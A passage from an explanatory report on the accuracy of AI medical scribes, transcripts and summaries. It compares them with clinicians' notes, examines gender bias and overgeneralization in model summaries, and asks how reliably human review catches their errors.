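Healthwatch's cases can't show how common such errors are, because they come from people who noticed one and reported it. Patients did often notice errors, but a patient who doesn't know what the test showed can't spot a missing "null". England has 27 scribes in use and no national oversight of them. Ontario's auditor had cited the UK as an example because NHS England told health organizations in April 2025 to use only scribes registered as medical devices. That comparison is now out of date, because guidance issued by the UK regulator on July 29, 2026 says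 that a scribe that summarizes a consultation for a clinician to review isn't a medical device.

### The patient's story

Some omissions are hard to call errors in any single note. Medical Economics' *AI scribes fail to note patient experiences, U.K. review finds* (2026) covers a review by Lucas Seuren and two colleagues at the University of Edinburgh, published on September 3, 2026. They conclude that notes from AI scribes leave out patients' own accounts of their illness, their values and their concerns. The scribes also remove small talk, from which a clinician can learn a good deal. For example, a patient explaining why she was late might mention that she no longer walks to the shops, which may point to a problem with her heart or knees.

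AI scribes also leave out hesitation. If a doctor asks, "Is everything all right at home?" and the patient pauses and says, "Um... yeah, fine", the note may record no problems at home. A court interpreter would have to keep the uncertainty, as in the Delaware witness's answer. The doctor in the room can see the patient's face and ask again, but a colleague who reads the note a month later sees only the denial. According to the review, some patients may also avoid subjects such as domestic violence or drug use while software is recording them.

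The evidence for these risks is thin. Only 13 of the review's 27 articles are empirical studies, and its discussion of risks relies mostly on editorials and opinion pieces. It is also unclear whether AI scribes are worse than doctors in this respect. A tired doctor who types "denies problems at home" leaves out the same pause. The review lists the comparison with human error as an open research question.

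### How good are clinicians' own notes?

The largest comparison comes from the US Veterans Health Administration. Ashok Reddy and colleagues published it in the *Annals of Internal Medicine* in April 2026. According to UW Medicine's *AI scribe tools produce lower quality medical notes compared to human clinicians* (2026), 11 AI scribes and 18 physicians, pharmacists and nurses wrote notes from recordings of five simulated visits. Thirty raters scored the notes without knowing who or what had written them, using a version of the Physician Documentation Quality Instrument (PDQI-9) that gave up to 5 points for each of ten qualities, such as accuracy, thoroughness and organization.

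The clinicians scored higher in all five visits:

| Visit | Clinicians | AI scribes |
|---|---|---|
| Back pain, with background noise | 43.8 | 20.3 |
| Chest pain, both speakers in masks | 42.2 | 34.8 |
| Heart failure, with a nurse | 38.4 | 32.8 |
| Pharmacy visit, patient with an accent | 39.6 | 36.3 |
| New patient, both speakers with accents | 41.8 | 38.7 |

The last two differences weren't statistically significant, according to Awesome Capital's *Physicians Beat AI Scribes on Clinical Note Quality, Study Shows* (2026). The noisy visit accounts for much of the gap, which averages 8.6 points across the five visits but 4.9 when that visit is excluded. Noise did more damage than accents, and so did poor audio in the Irish courts' test.

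The scribes also scored lower on all ten qualities. HealthDay's *ACP Lower Quality Scores Seen for AI Versus Human Generated Visit Notes* (2026) reports that the gap was largest for thoroughness, at 1.23 points out of 5, and about a point for organization and usefulness. For freedom from hallucination, it was 0.9 points.

The comparison may favor the clinicians because they weren't writing between patients at the end of a long day and each visit had only three human notes. The products are probably old, too. The Hospitalist describes the study as part of an agency-sponsored "technology sprint". If this is the competition in Microsoft's *DAX Copilot AI-powered solution wins AI Tech Sprint to reduce clinician burnout* (2024), it began in January 2024 and lasted 120 days, so the scribes would be more than two years older than the ones Fox and colleagues tested. The researchers' contracts kept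 them from reporting results for individual products.

The questionnaire has weaknesses too. In a 2017 study that Fox and colleagues cite, two ratings of the same 220 emergency department notes had a correlation of 0.07, which is close to no agreement. Averaging several raters' scores helps. Random disagreement could still explain a gap of 3 points, though it would not easily explain one of 23.5. People who use a scribe also seem to rate its notes generously. In Permanente Medicine's *Quality assurance informs large-scale use of ambient AI clinical documentation*, 1,252 responses from users averaged 4.35 out of 5, while the AI notes in the Veterans study averaged about 3.3 per question.

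### Studies in which AI notes did as well or better

A small outpatient trial found the opposite of the Veterans study. In *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology*, evaluators compared 18 pairs of notes, one by a clinician and one by an AI scribe for the same appointment. The AI notes averaged 37.06 out of 40, and the clinicians' notes averaged 34.6.

| Quality (out of 5) | Clinicians | AI scribe |
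|---|---|---|
| Thorough | 3.94 | 4.56 |
| Organized | 3.89 | 4.67 |
| Accurate | 4.83 | 4.67 |

The AI notes left out less but contained slightly more incorrect information. A hospital manager might accept that trade-off, but an interpreter's code would not allow it, because interpreters must neither omit nor add anything, and doing better on one duty doesn't make up for doing worse on the other. With only 18 pairs, the difference in accuracy could also be due to chance.

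In other comparisons, AI notes came closer to human ones. *Ambient Documentation Systems in Emergency Medicine*, a review, describes a study of 710 emergency visits that compared the product Abridge with human scribes, who accompany doctors and write their notes for them. Abridge's notes were similar in quality to the scribes' for adults but worse for children. One possible reason is that a child's visit usually has at least three speakers, and the person who describes the symptoms often isn't the patient. Physicians also typed more of the note themselves and spent more time on it with Abridge than with a human scribe. A hospital in Singapore piloted its own AI scribe and found the notes comparable to clinicians', according to *Impact of an Ambient AI Scribe Among Clinicians and Patients*.

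Clinicians' notes contain apparent inventions as well. In a vendor's study that Fox and colleagues cite, raters reported hallucinations in 31 percent of AI notes and 20 percent of physicians' notes on the same visits. Some of the physicians' "hallucinations" may have been true. A doctor who sees a swollen ankle may write it down without mentioning it aloud, so the recording will contain no source for it. The software works only from what people say, so its note can match the recording perfectly and still lack the most important finding of the visit. A fair comparison would therefore need a video or an observer in the room.

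These studies suggest that a good clinician with enough time writes a more accurate note than the AI scribes tested so far, especially when the sound is poor. They don't show that the same is true of a rushed clinician who writes up eight patients from memory at the end of the day. Fox and colleagues tested the newest products but included no human notes.

### What clinicians gain

Clinicians mostly like scribes. At the University of California, San Francisco, about 70 percent of physicians use one, and Robert Wachter, who chairs its department of medicine, says around 90 percent of those love it. Scribes save much less than the 5 or 10 minutes a visit he had expected, but some of the saved time goes into what he calls "actual, genuine human contact". Doctors can look at their patients instead of a keyboard, and the hospital may lose fewer doctors to burnout.

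The best figures on time savings come from an April 2026 study in the medical journal JAMA. It followed 8,581 clinicians at five US health systems from June 2023 to August 2025, of whom 1,809 started using the AI scribes Abridge, Ambience or DAX Copilot. For every eight hours of scheduled appointments, the users spent 16 fewer minutes on documentation. They also saw about one more patient every two weeks. Their time in the records system outside scheduled hours didn't change significantly.

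Researchers have measured these benefits more carefully than the errors. *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (2025) randomly assigned 238 physicians to DAX Copilot, Nabla or their usual way of working between November 2024 and January 2025. The main outcome was time spent writing notes. According to Fox and colleagues, the trial relied on a survey to assess errors and did not audit the notes.

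The time saved in the JAMA study is also small for each patient. Eight hours of 20-minute appointments is 24 visits, so saving 16 minutes comes to 40 seconds a visit. As with probation officers' notes, playing back the recording to check a draft could easily take longer than that.

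## Summaries: selection, emphasis and impartiality

A one-page summary of an hour's conversation must leave most of it out. The professional codes mostly avoid this problem. Florida forbids court interpreters to summarize, and court reporters take down nearly every word. AI products routinely write summaries, so a rule against omission can't govern them as it stands. But other institutions have long edited people's words, and they have rules about how far an editor may go.

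### Hansard and minutes

Hansard is the official report of debates in the British Parliament. A parliamentary committee defined its standard, and Erskine May, the main guide to parliamentary procedure, repeats the definition. Under that definition, as quoted in *Unfit for Hansard?* (Feldman, 2025), the report is "not strictly verbatim". Editors drop repetitions and correct obvious mistakes, but they leave out "nothing that adds to the meaning of the speech or illustrates the argument". During a dispute over an omission from the report, an MP quoted only part of this definition, and the Speaker read out the rest (Hansard, 1984).

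Suppose an MP says, "The bridge is unsafe. Unsafe! The engineers told the minister on Tuesday, sorry, on Thursday." Hansard could reduce this to "The bridge is unsafe. The engineers told the minister on Thursday," because voters learn nothing about the bridge from the slip. A court reporter would keep such a slip by a witness, since it may help a jury judge the witness's memory.

Editors can abuse the freedom to cut. In New Zealand, the chief reporter used to remove seemingly irrelevant passages from members' speeches. After complaints, the Reporting Debates and Printing Committee resolved in 1893 that irrelevance should no longer justify omitting any substantial part of a speech. NAJIT likewise doesn't want interpreters to judge relevance. Superiors can also press editors to cut. Feldman quotes a Speaker of the House of Commons who announced in 2008 that two remarks MPs had made from their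 seats would disappear from the permanent record. In a US federal transcript, by contrast, a struck remark stays in, along with the order to strike it.

Minutes leave out much more than Hansard does. They usually record what a meeting decided and who has to act on it, and omit most of the discussion. Minutes that report a 5–4 vote against a building permit without giving the reasons are still faithful, because readers know what minutes are for.

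Readers draw conclusions from what a record leaves out. If an argument isn't in Hansard, they can be fairly sure that nobody made it, but they can't conclude this when an argument is missing from the minutes of a meeting. Someone reading an AI summary of a meeting often doesn't know whether it was meant to include every argument, and the software may not have been consistent about this.

### Restating the duties

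Four of the seven duties apply to a summary unchanged: add nothing, mark what is unclear or inaudible, correct errors, and answer for the result. The other three need new wording. The wording in the right-hand column is a proposal and doesn't come from any code.

| Duty | In a full record | In a summary |
|---|---|---|
| Leave nothing out | Keep every statement | Keep whatever could change a reader's conclusion or decision, and tell readers what kind of material is missing |
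| Change nothing | Keep the meaning and register, and the exact words where the rules require them | Reword, but keep who said it, how sure they were and how widely the claim applies |
| Take no side | Render all speakers alike | Also select and phrase facts in the same way, whoever they concern |

The first of these still depends on someone's judgment about what readers need. The third is easier to test because it doesn't require agreement on what an ideal summary would contain.

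### The same care record for a man and a woman

Rickman (2025), in *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care*, measured impartiality by having AI models summarize the same records twice, once with the person described as a woman and once as a man. The records were "pen portraits" from a London local authority, dated 2010 to 2020, in which social workers describe an older person's care needs.

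Rickman started with 3,046 people and kept portraits of 200 to 500 words, then removed those that would make no sense with the gender changed, such as ones that mentioned a mastectomy. Meta's Llama 3 corrected the spelling and punctuation of the rest and produced a second version of each with the gender swapped. For example, "Mrs Smith is an 87 year old, white British woman" became "Mr Smith is an 87 year old, white British man". A program counted the words in every sentence and rejected pairs that differed in anything but gendered words, which left 617 pairs.

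Four models summarized both versions: Llama 3 and Google's Gemma, both from 2024, and Google's T5 and Meta's BART, both from 2019. Each model wrote summaries at six maximum lengths, and together they produced 29,616 summaries, or 14,808 pairs.

The test relies on a definition called counterfactual fairness. If A is the person's gender, X is everything else in the record and Ŷ is the output, a model is fair when, for every possible output y,

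P(Ŷ(A←a) = y | A = a, X = x) = P(Ŷ(A←a′) = y | A = a, X = x)

Changing "she" to "he" must not change the probability of any output. A model rarely summarizes the same text identically twice, so Rickman looked for consistent differences across all the pairs of summaries. Rickman measured how positive the language was, how often the summaries used words about topics such as physical health, and how often they used each individual word.

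The measures of positive language were the weakest. One of the three programs Rickman tried scored the original records differently when only the gender changed, so Rickman dropped it. Scores from the other two were barely correlated (0.09). The word counts are easier to interpret.

Llama 3 showed no significant gender difference in topics or individual words. T5 and BART showed some, and Gemma showed the most:

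| Words in Gemma's summaries | About women | About men |
|---|---|---|
| Physical health terms | 14,391 | 15,065 |
| Mental health terms | 3,351 | 3,623 |
| "unable" | 276 | 373 |
| "complex" | 105 | 167 |
| "disabled" | 1 | 18 |
| "text" | 5,042 | 2,726 |

The last row reflects a difference in style. Gemma more often began a woman's summary with a phrase such as "The text describes", and a man's with the man and his needs. In one pair, the summary said that an 84-year-old man living alone had "a complex medical history, no care package and poor mobility", while it described a woman with the identical record as "independent and able to maintain her personal care" despite her limitations. In another pair, the man's summary named his delirium, chest infection and Covid-19, while the woman's called them "health complications".

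Most of these sentences aren't false. Rickman searched all the summaries for 54 medical terms and found only 18 cases in which a model had invented one. The differences came mainly from selection and wording, so someone who checked the woman's summary against her record might approve every sentence, and would see the bias only by comparing her summary with the man's.

### What the gender swap can't show

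The gender swap tests impartiality, not accuracy. A model that omitted half of everyone's illnesses would pass, although its summaries would be terrible. The swap also can't show which of two differing summaries is better, so someone still has to compare both with the record. For example, Gemma described one man as "a disabled individual" and the matching woman as "a wheelchair user", which is more informative.

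A difference can also matter without being statistically significant. BART's summary of one woman included a sentence about her "unwise decisions about her care needs" that was missing from the man's. The word "unwise" appeared 12 times for women and 5 times for men, a difference that could be due to chance. But Rickman points out that a single such sentence could affect how a care professional treats that person.

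Rickman didn't test whether the summaries changed anyone's care, or ask social workers to summarize the same records. The portraits were short and came from one part of London. Llama 3 also prepared the texts it later summarized, which might have favored it, although the word-count check limits this risk.

Nobody appears to have repeated the test on models from 2026. Google responded to the study by saying that Gemma had reached its third generation, according to Digital Watch's *AI tools risk gender bias in women’s health care*. The study did test an older model, but that isn't evidence that the bias has gone. The closest recent result concerns medical reasoning. *Evaluating the Presence of Sex Bias in Clinical Reasoning* (2026) found that current models have stable sex biases that differ from model to model. Letting the models decline to name a patient's sex made them assign one less often,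 but differences in their diagnoses remained.

*EQUITRIAGE* (2026), a study of emergency department triage, refines the swap by changing the patient's gender and first name together, then each separately. "Keisha, 59-year-old female" becomes "Keisha, 59-year-old male" in one version and "Aaliyah, 59-year-old female" in another. If the output changes as much for Aaliyah as for the male Keisha, gender probably isn't the cause. A council could check its own software the same way, using its own records, and Rickman has published the code.

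### Summaries that claim more than the research

A summary can also be partial toward a conclusion by making it sound firmer or broader than the source does. In *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, Peters and Chin-Yee looked for this in ten models' summaries of scientific papers, 4,900 in all. The models, from early 2024 and March 2025, summarized 200 abstracts from leading journals, and some also summarized 100 full medical articles.

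They counted a summary as overgeneralized if it made at least one of three changes that the original had avoided:

| Change | Original | AI summary |
|---|---|---|
| From the people studied to a general rule | Patients given aspirin after a hip or knee replacement had more blood clots within 90 days than those given enoxaparin | Enoxaparin is more effective than aspirin at preventing clots after these operations |
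| From past to present tense | Caffeinated coffee "did not result in" significantly more early heartbeats | Coffee "does not significantly increase" them |
| From a finding to advice | The results support a Mediterranean diet for certain heart patients | The diet "should be considered as a preferred dietary approach" |

Two researchers classified the texts. A third classified 100 of the texts without knowing which came from a model, and mostly agreed with the first two (kappa of 0.79 to 0.95). The next table shows how many of 100 medical abstracts the newer models overgeneralized. Twenty of the abstracts already contained a broad claim, so a model could overgeneralize at most 80.

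| Model | Simple request | Told not to introduce inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 71 | 73 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 48 | 61 |
| DeepSeek | 29 | 67 |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 26 | Not tested |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 22 | Not tested |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 14 | 8 |

Asking for accuracy made broad claims more likely in every model tested this way except Claude. Peters and Chin-Yee don't know why. At a temperature of 0, the setting that makes a model's output least random, the odds of a broad claim were 76 percent lower than at 0.7. Most people who use a chatbot's website can't change the temperature.

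For the full articles, the researchers also compared the AI summaries with those that medical experts write for doctors in NEJM Journal Watch. The experts' summaries were not significantly more likely than the articles to contain broad claims. For summaries by GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek, the odds of broad claims were nearly five times as high as for the experts'. This is a demanding comparison, because a university press office promoting its own research might have done much worse than Journal Watch.

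The main objection, which Grawitch makes in *AI Overgeneralizes Science*, is that what counts as an error depends on the summary's purpose. A doctor reading about coffee and heartbeats wants to know what coffee does now, so the present tense is unlikely to mislead them. Peters and Chin-Yee accept that a broad claim can be justified, but they didn't check whether the broader claims in the summaries were. Their percentages therefore measure how often the summaries broadened the wording, whether or not the broader claim was true.

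Still, someone who asks for a summary wants to know what the researchers concluded, and an interpreter could not defend a stronger version by arguing that it was probably true. In testimony, even the tense can be decisive, as when speech recognition turned "I didn't know that" into "I don't know that".

### Overstatement in 2026 models

There seems to be no direct repeat of this study on models from 2026 either. Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett (2026), in *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents*, tested a related task on much newer systems. Each system read many documents and wrote a report with citations. For every main conclusion, one AI agent searched the cited documents for support, and a second searched for anything that qualified or contradicted it. A judge then scored the conclusion from 1 (faithful) to 5 (fundamentally misleading), with 3 or more meaning that it materially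 overstated the evidence. These are the results on the largest of four sets of questions:

| System | Materially overstated | Severely overstated (4 or 5) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 27.4% | 2.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 28.9% | 3.2% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 51.5% | 3.6% |
| QUEST | 55.2% | 11.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 59.5% | 6.2% |
| DR Tulu | 61.3% | 7.1% |
| Gemini Deep Research | 93.4% | 35.3% |

The middle column may be too harsh, because the task is harder than summarizing one paper and a determined critic can object to most conclusions. The severe cases are more worrying. Luna also opened only 19 percent of the pages it cited, which is a little like certifying a transcript after hearing a fifth of the tape. Claude models were the most careful in the 2025 study, but OpenAI's were the most careful in this one, so a company's earlier results are not a reliable guide for buyers.

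One possible cause is that models overrate general statements. *Generics in science communication* (2026) found that language models rated scientific conclusions higher than both laypeople and experts did. ChatGPT-5 also preferred unqualified statements for reporting science, while people clearly did not.

Stricter instructions can make a model understate conclusions. *CalBrief* (2026), a small test with 16 sets of papers, gave models explicit rules for matching each conclusion to the strength of its evidence, and the models became systematically too cautious. That would also violate AUSIT's code, which forbids practitioners to strengthen or soften a message. A summary that changes "the drug works" to "the drug might work" misrepresents the source as much as one that makes the opposite change.

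On narrower tasks, recent models distort very little. *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026) compared models' answers to questions about cancer research papers with experts' answers. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro invented or distorted nothing in 75 answers each. They omitted details that the experts had given, with 67 and 68 omissions respectively, but in 62 and 51 cases they gave correct information that the experts had left out. Counting only the models' omissions would have hidden the fact that the experts had also been selective.

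### Legal texts and testimony

*Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2026) compares human summaries with those of five models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. One of its five collections contains European Union legal texts in 24 languages. Three people rated each summary without knowing who or what had written it.

Across the five collections, the raters ranked the human summary above any given model's in 66 to 90 percent of cases. Human summaries scored 0.17 to 0.51 points higher out of 5 on faithfulness and informativeness, while GPT and Claude scored 0.13 to 0.25 points higher on coherence. This is a problem for busy lawyers, because a summary that reads smoothly but leaves out important material gives no sign that it needs checking.

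Two findings qualify the human advantage. In a collection of science news, the human summaries scored below the models' average when the researchers checked them against the source alone, because the writers had added background. Most of this background was accurate, and the instructions invited explanation, but under an interpreter's code it would count as an addition. People also used a more varied vocabulary than the models, which can be a fault in legal writing, where a reader may assume that "tenant" and "occupier" are two different people.

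These averages cover several kinds of document, and a statute is much easier to summarize impartially than a hearing. A hearing has opposing sides that want different sentences kept. Suppose a witness tells one lawyer that the traffic light was red, then admits to the other, "I can't be certain." The summary "The witness testified that the light was red" contains nothing false, but it helps one side. A faithful summary would include both answers and cite the transcript page for each, so that the other lawyer could find the admission.

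A court could adapt the gender swap to test for this by exchanging the two parties' names throughout a transcript and having the software summarize both versions. Treating the plaintiff's evidence more favorably in both versions would indicate bias toward a role, while treating the same named person more favorably in both would indicate bias toward a name. As with Rickman's study, the court would need many transcripts to separate bias from chance.

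### Whose words survive in social work

Social workers' notes combine most of these problems because they are summaries, they describe people with little power to correct them, and officials use them to decide about care. In *Scribe and prejudice?* (February 2026), the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, studied AI tools that write such notes. Its researchers interviewed 39 social workers and managers at 17 local authorities in England and Scotland between spring and autumn 2025, according to CASCAIDr (2026), a social care advice organization.

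Most of the reaction was positive. Local Government Lawyer's *AI transcription tools in social work introducing new risks* describes enthusiastic social workers, many of whom reported saving time. The institute's Imogen Parker argues in *Scribe and prejudice* (2026) that the tools could let them spend considerably more time with the people in their care. But the institute found risks of bias and hallucination that nobody was fully assessing, and called current approaches to ethics and evaluation "limited and light-touch". By then, 85 local authorities were using the tools, according to *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), an account of the research by the Christian charity CARE.

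The most alarming errors that CARE mentions are false warnings of suicidal thoughts in official records. Such a warning is clearly an addition, and it is dangerous because a later reader might treat a parent as a risk to themselves or their children over something the parent never said. The interviews were with staff rather than the people the notes describe, and they can show that such errors happen but not how often.

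The Probation Institute's *Scribe and Prejudice* quotes the institute's wider concern that the tools create "new mechanisms for people's experiences to be misrepresented". A summary can misrepresent someone without inventing a fact. Suppose a father says, "I lose my rag when he won't go to bed, so I go outside until I've calmed down." A summary might read, "Father reports difficulty managing anger at bedtime." The professional phrase keeps the problem but omits his solution, which could matter a great deal to a family court.

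Social workers wrote sentences like that long before AI, so a fair test would compare the software's notes with social workers' own notes of the same visits. It would also check whether the notes included the father's explanation, and whether they would have included a mother's. It is probably safest to quote statements that could affect a decision about a child. The father's full sentence is only 18 words long, and quoting it lets the judge decide what he meant.

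## Whether human review makes up for AI errors

Organizations that adopt AI scribes and transcripts usually answer reports of errors by pointing out that a person checks the output. In June 2026, health officials, insurers and technology companies met to discuss AI in Canadian health care and heard about the Ontario audit. According to the C.D. Howe Institute's *Scaling Up* (2026), they agreed that human review is still a necessary safeguard against AI scribes' errors. However, *From authoring to editing*, a paper on training doctors to use these tools, argues that review protects patients only if reviewers can spot the errors and actually do the reviewing. It concludes that the published evidence on AI scribes does not show that either condition is met.

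### The transcriptionists' standard

Hospitals combined speech recognition with human checking long before AI scribes. A doctor dictates a note, software turns the dictation into a draft, and a medical transcriptionist corrects the draft against the recording. The doctor then reads and signs it.

The Association for Healthcare Documentation Integrity (AHDI) represents transcriptionists and the human scribes who write notes during visits. Its *Healthcare Documentation Quality Assessment and Management Best Practices* (2025) recommends a minimum score of 98 out of 100. A reviewer starts at 100 and subtracts 3 points for each critical error, 1 for each noncritical error and at most half a point for a minor slip such as a typo. A critical error is one that endangers the patient, alters care or treatment, makes billing less accurate, breaks privacy law or another regulation, or adversely affects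 a legal outcome. Examples include a wrong dose, "left" written for "right" and missing relevant text.

A single critical error therefore fails a document of any length, which makes the standard much stricter than 98 percent word accuracy. A 500-word note whose only wrong word is the dose has a word error rate of 0.2 percent, but it scores 97 and fails. AHDI also describes a more lenient method that divides the points by the number of lines, so a document of 150 lines or more can pass with a critical error. AHDI lists this as a disadvantage.

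Transcriptionists must leave a blank when they can't make out a word, and the doctor has to fill it before signing. AHDI says a "best guess" is never appropriate and "an accurate report is more important than a complete report". Failing to flag a serious contradiction is a critical error, for example if the patient reports weakness but the examination findings include normal strength.

Other staff check the transcriptionists' work against the full audio when it is available. They review everything a new employee writes before it enters the record, then move to random samples once the employee is reliable. The Joint Commission (2022), which accredits US hospitals, advises them to train quality staff in AHDI's scoring methods and suggests starting with 3 percent of the department's budget for this work. AHDI wants quality checks on all notes, however created, so a hospital could reasonably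 check a new AI scribe, or a major update to one, as it would a new employee.

### Dictated notes in 2016

The best evidence that human review works comes from this older arrangement. In *Analysis of Errors in Dictated Clinical Documents Assisted by Speech Recognition Software*, Zhou, Blackley and colleagues (2018) followed 217 notes that 144 doctors in Massachusetts and Colorado dictated in 2016. They compared three versions of each note with a careful transcript of the recording. They counted an error as clinically significant if it could plausibly change how someone interpreted the note and so affect the patient's future care, including through billing or a lawsuit.

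| Version | Errors per 100 words | Clinically significant errors | Notes with at least one of these |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software's draft | 7.4 | 468 | 63.6% |
| After the transcriptionist | 0.4 | 41 | 14.7% |
| After the doctor signed | 0.3 | 21 | 7.8% |

The transcriptionists removed about 91 percent of the clinically significant errors, and the doctors then removed about half of the rest. The finished notes were roughly as accurate as typed ones, in which the same research group had earlier found 0.45 errors per 100 words. Still, about one signed note in 13 contained an error that would probably count as critical under AHDI's standard. In one, the doctor had prescribed oxycodone, an opioid, every four hours "as needed". The software dropped "as needed", and neither the transcriptionist nor the doctor put it back.

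The doctors had a harder job than these figures suggest, because they were left with the errors a trained checker had missed. But some clearly hadn't read their notes carefully. Sixteen signed notes still contained the question marks and blanks that transcriptionists had used to mark unintelligible words, and in three of them the missing word was clinically significant. A signature, or the confirmation of review that Ontario's auditor wants from clinicians, is therefore weak evidence that anyone has checked the text.

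The software's error rate in the study is out of date, and dictation is an easier task than an AI scribe's because the doctor has already decided what belongs in the note and is speaking to have it written down. The study's findings on the two human checks are more useful. The transcriptionist removed most of the errors, but the usual arrangement with an AI scribe drops the transcriptionist and keeps only the doctor's review.

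### The pilot at UC Davis

In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, Taylor (2026) reports on a pilot at the University of California, Davis, in July and August 2024. Thirty-one volunteer physicians used an AI scribe for 7,545 notes and graded 356 of the drafts, all from their own visits. They rated each error from 0 to 5 by the harm it could do if nobody corrected it.

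| Problem | Drafts | Rated 4 or 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | 64 (18.0%) | 7 |
| Hallucination | 41 (11.5%) | 9 |
| Something really said, but wrongly included or attributed | 33 (9.3%) | 5 |
| Bias | 4 (1.1%) | 2 |

Nineteen drafts, or 5.3 percent, had at least one error rated 4 or 5. One included an instruction for a patient with ankle pain to start taking aspirin, which the doctor had not planned. Others recorded diabetes in a patient who didn't have it or left out a CT scan that the doctor had discussed. Omissions were the most common problem, but hallucinations were about twice as likely to be serious.

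If the graded drafts were typical, about 400 of the 7,545 contained a serious error. They may not have been typical, since the physicians were early adopters and most graded fewer than the 20 notes requested. The physicians also graded from memory, usually about four hours after the visit. Even so, the share of graded drafts with omissions is close to the 15.4 percent that Fox and colleagues found when they audited three newer products using a very different method.

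These figures describe drafts, so they can't show how many errors remained after the doctors had edited and signed the notes. The vendor measured editing, but for technical reasons it could supply figures for only 960 individual notes. In the median note, doctors changed 9 percent of the words. They changed nothing in 143 notes, or 14.9 percent. Averages for individual doctors ranged from 1.9 to 69.3 percent of words changed.

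Doctors may have read those 143 notes carefully and found nothing that needed changing, since they had no quality concerns about 68 percent of the drafts they graded. Editing a note doesn't prove that a doctor read it all carefully, because a doctor may reword the first paragraph and miss a wrong dose in the last. If serious errors were as common in the unedited notes as in the graded ones, about eight of the 143 went into the record with a serious error. The true number is probably lower, because doctors presumably left the better drafts unedited.

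*Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting*, a study of one US medical group, has a similar weakness. Its clinicians considered their AI scribe safe as long as they checked each note before submitting it, but the evidence was their own audit of randomly chosen notes. A doctor who misses an error when signing a note may well miss it again in an audit.

### How many errors reviewers catch

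A more direct test is to plant errors in a text and count how many the reviewers find. Biro and colleagues did this in 2025 with AI-drafted messages to patients, in a separate study from their test of two scribes. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) report in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* that the physicians caught only about a quarter to a third of the errors. They missed omissions about as often as factual errors.

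These rates may not apply to AI scribes, because writing to a patient is a different task from checking a note of a visit the doctor has just had. But if doctors miss errors in notes at a similar rate, the UC Davis drafts contained more errors than the pilot counted, because it included only those that doctors noticed.

People also miss errors when they have the recording. Harrington and a colleague, James Tompkinson, ran a pilot study in 2026 in which participants corrected AI transcripts of interviews with good audio. According to Harrington and colleagues, fewer than half of the participants corrected wrong place names and pronouns. Specialists do better but still miss errors. When two trained annotators in Zhou's study marked errors in the same notes, each missed about 22 percent of the errors the other found.

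Reviewers are best at catching nonsense. *Transforming Cardiology with AI* describes a cardiology clinic where the AI scribe changed pantoprazole, a stomach medicine, into "plantenzorg", Dutch for "plant care", and nebivolol, a heart drug, into a sentence meaning that the patient reported no fun. Any doctor would notice these errors. Reviewers find it much harder to spot a wrong but plausible drug and dose, or the mistranscriptions in police interviews that look and sound right. Review therefore removes the errors that would have misled few readers anyway and leaves text that looks more reliable than it is.

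### Priming

People who have read a draft transcript tend to hear its words in the recording. This priming is one reason they miss errors even when they have the audio. Suppose a muffled voice on a police recording says "I showed it to him", and the transcript has "I sold it to him". An officer who reads the transcript while listening may clearly hear "sold". Someone who listens without the transcript might hear "showed" or be unable to tell.

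In a 2021 article in the *Criminal Law Journal*, the linguists Fraser and Kinoshita warned that unreliable transcripts of indistinct recordings can mislead lawyers and even judges without their noticing. Harrington and colleagues explain that such research shows an existing transcript can significantly change what listeners perceive. Information about the circumstances of a recording can also change what they perceive.

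Training seems to give only limited protection. Despite extensive phonetic training, Harrington's team at first missed several errors when correcting the software's drafts. Zhou's team also had the transcriptionist's version open while preparing its reference transcripts. If that version primed them, the reference transcripts included some of the transcriptionists' errors, and the true error rate after review was higher than 0.4 percent.

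People primed by a transcript can still catch errors by listening to the recording. In *Smith*, the judge heard the suspect's question correctly despite the error in the transcript. But he knew that the case might depend on that sentence, and most checkers don't know in advance which sentence is wrong. Priming may also be weaker when the speech is clear. Harrington and colleagues want more research on how strongly AI transcripts prime the people who check them.

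A simple precaution would be for the reviewer to transcribe the most important passages by ear before reading the draft, then compare the two. This would be too slow for whole recordings, because transcribing speech from scratch takes people four to ten times as long as the recording, but it would be practical for a confession, a drug dose or a threat.

### Who checks, when, and against what

"Human review" can mean several different things. None of the studies above compared them directly, so the table partly relies on inference.

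| Type of review | Likely to catch | Likely to miss |
|---|---|---|
| An outsider with the recording | Misheard, dropped and invented words | Anything nobody said aloud, and errors that priming hides |
| A participant, from memory, the same day | False statements and important omissions | Exact wording and small details |
| A participant, from memory, days later | Nonsense and contradictions | Most omissions and plausible errors |
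| Anyone with the machine's transcript but no recording | Differences between summary and transcript | Errors in the transcript |
| An outsider with only the summary | Contradictions within the summary | Almost everything else |

A participant knows things that an outsider doesn't, such as what a doctor saw but didn't say aloud. AHDI notes that transcriptionists at outside companies tend to leave more blanks, partly because they often can't see the patient's records or ask the doctor. But participants may have an interest in the result. A probation officer who forgot to ask an important question has little reason to point out that the summary doesn't mention it.

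Delays in review matter because, without a recording, a participant has only memory to check against. In Zhou's study, half of the notes went unsigned for more than 23 hours, and one for 146 days. Other staff could read the unsigned notes, so an error could affect a patient's care before the doctor reviewed the note.

Human review is least reliable when it covers only the summary. Harrington and colleagues point out that many systems generate a summary automatically and that the human check may cover only that summary. They give Justice Transcribe, the English probation service's tool, as an example. Suppose a man tells his probation officer, "I haven't seen my brother since March", and the software drops the "n't". A summary faithful to the transcript will repeat the error, and only the officer's memory or the recording could reveal it.

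Review would probably work best with two reviewers, much as it did under medicine's older arrangement. An outsider would compare the text with the recording, and a participant would then add what the recording doesn't contain. Few hospitals could afford this for every AI note, since the software saves less than a minute per visit. But they could review a random sample this way before deleting the audio, as AHDI recommends for transcriptionists' work.

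### Links, confidence marks and a second model

Software can also help the reviewer, for example by linking each sentence of a note to the passage that supports it. These links should make additions and alterations quicker to check, particularly if they play the recording instead of opening the machine's transcript, but they don't help the reviewer find omissions.

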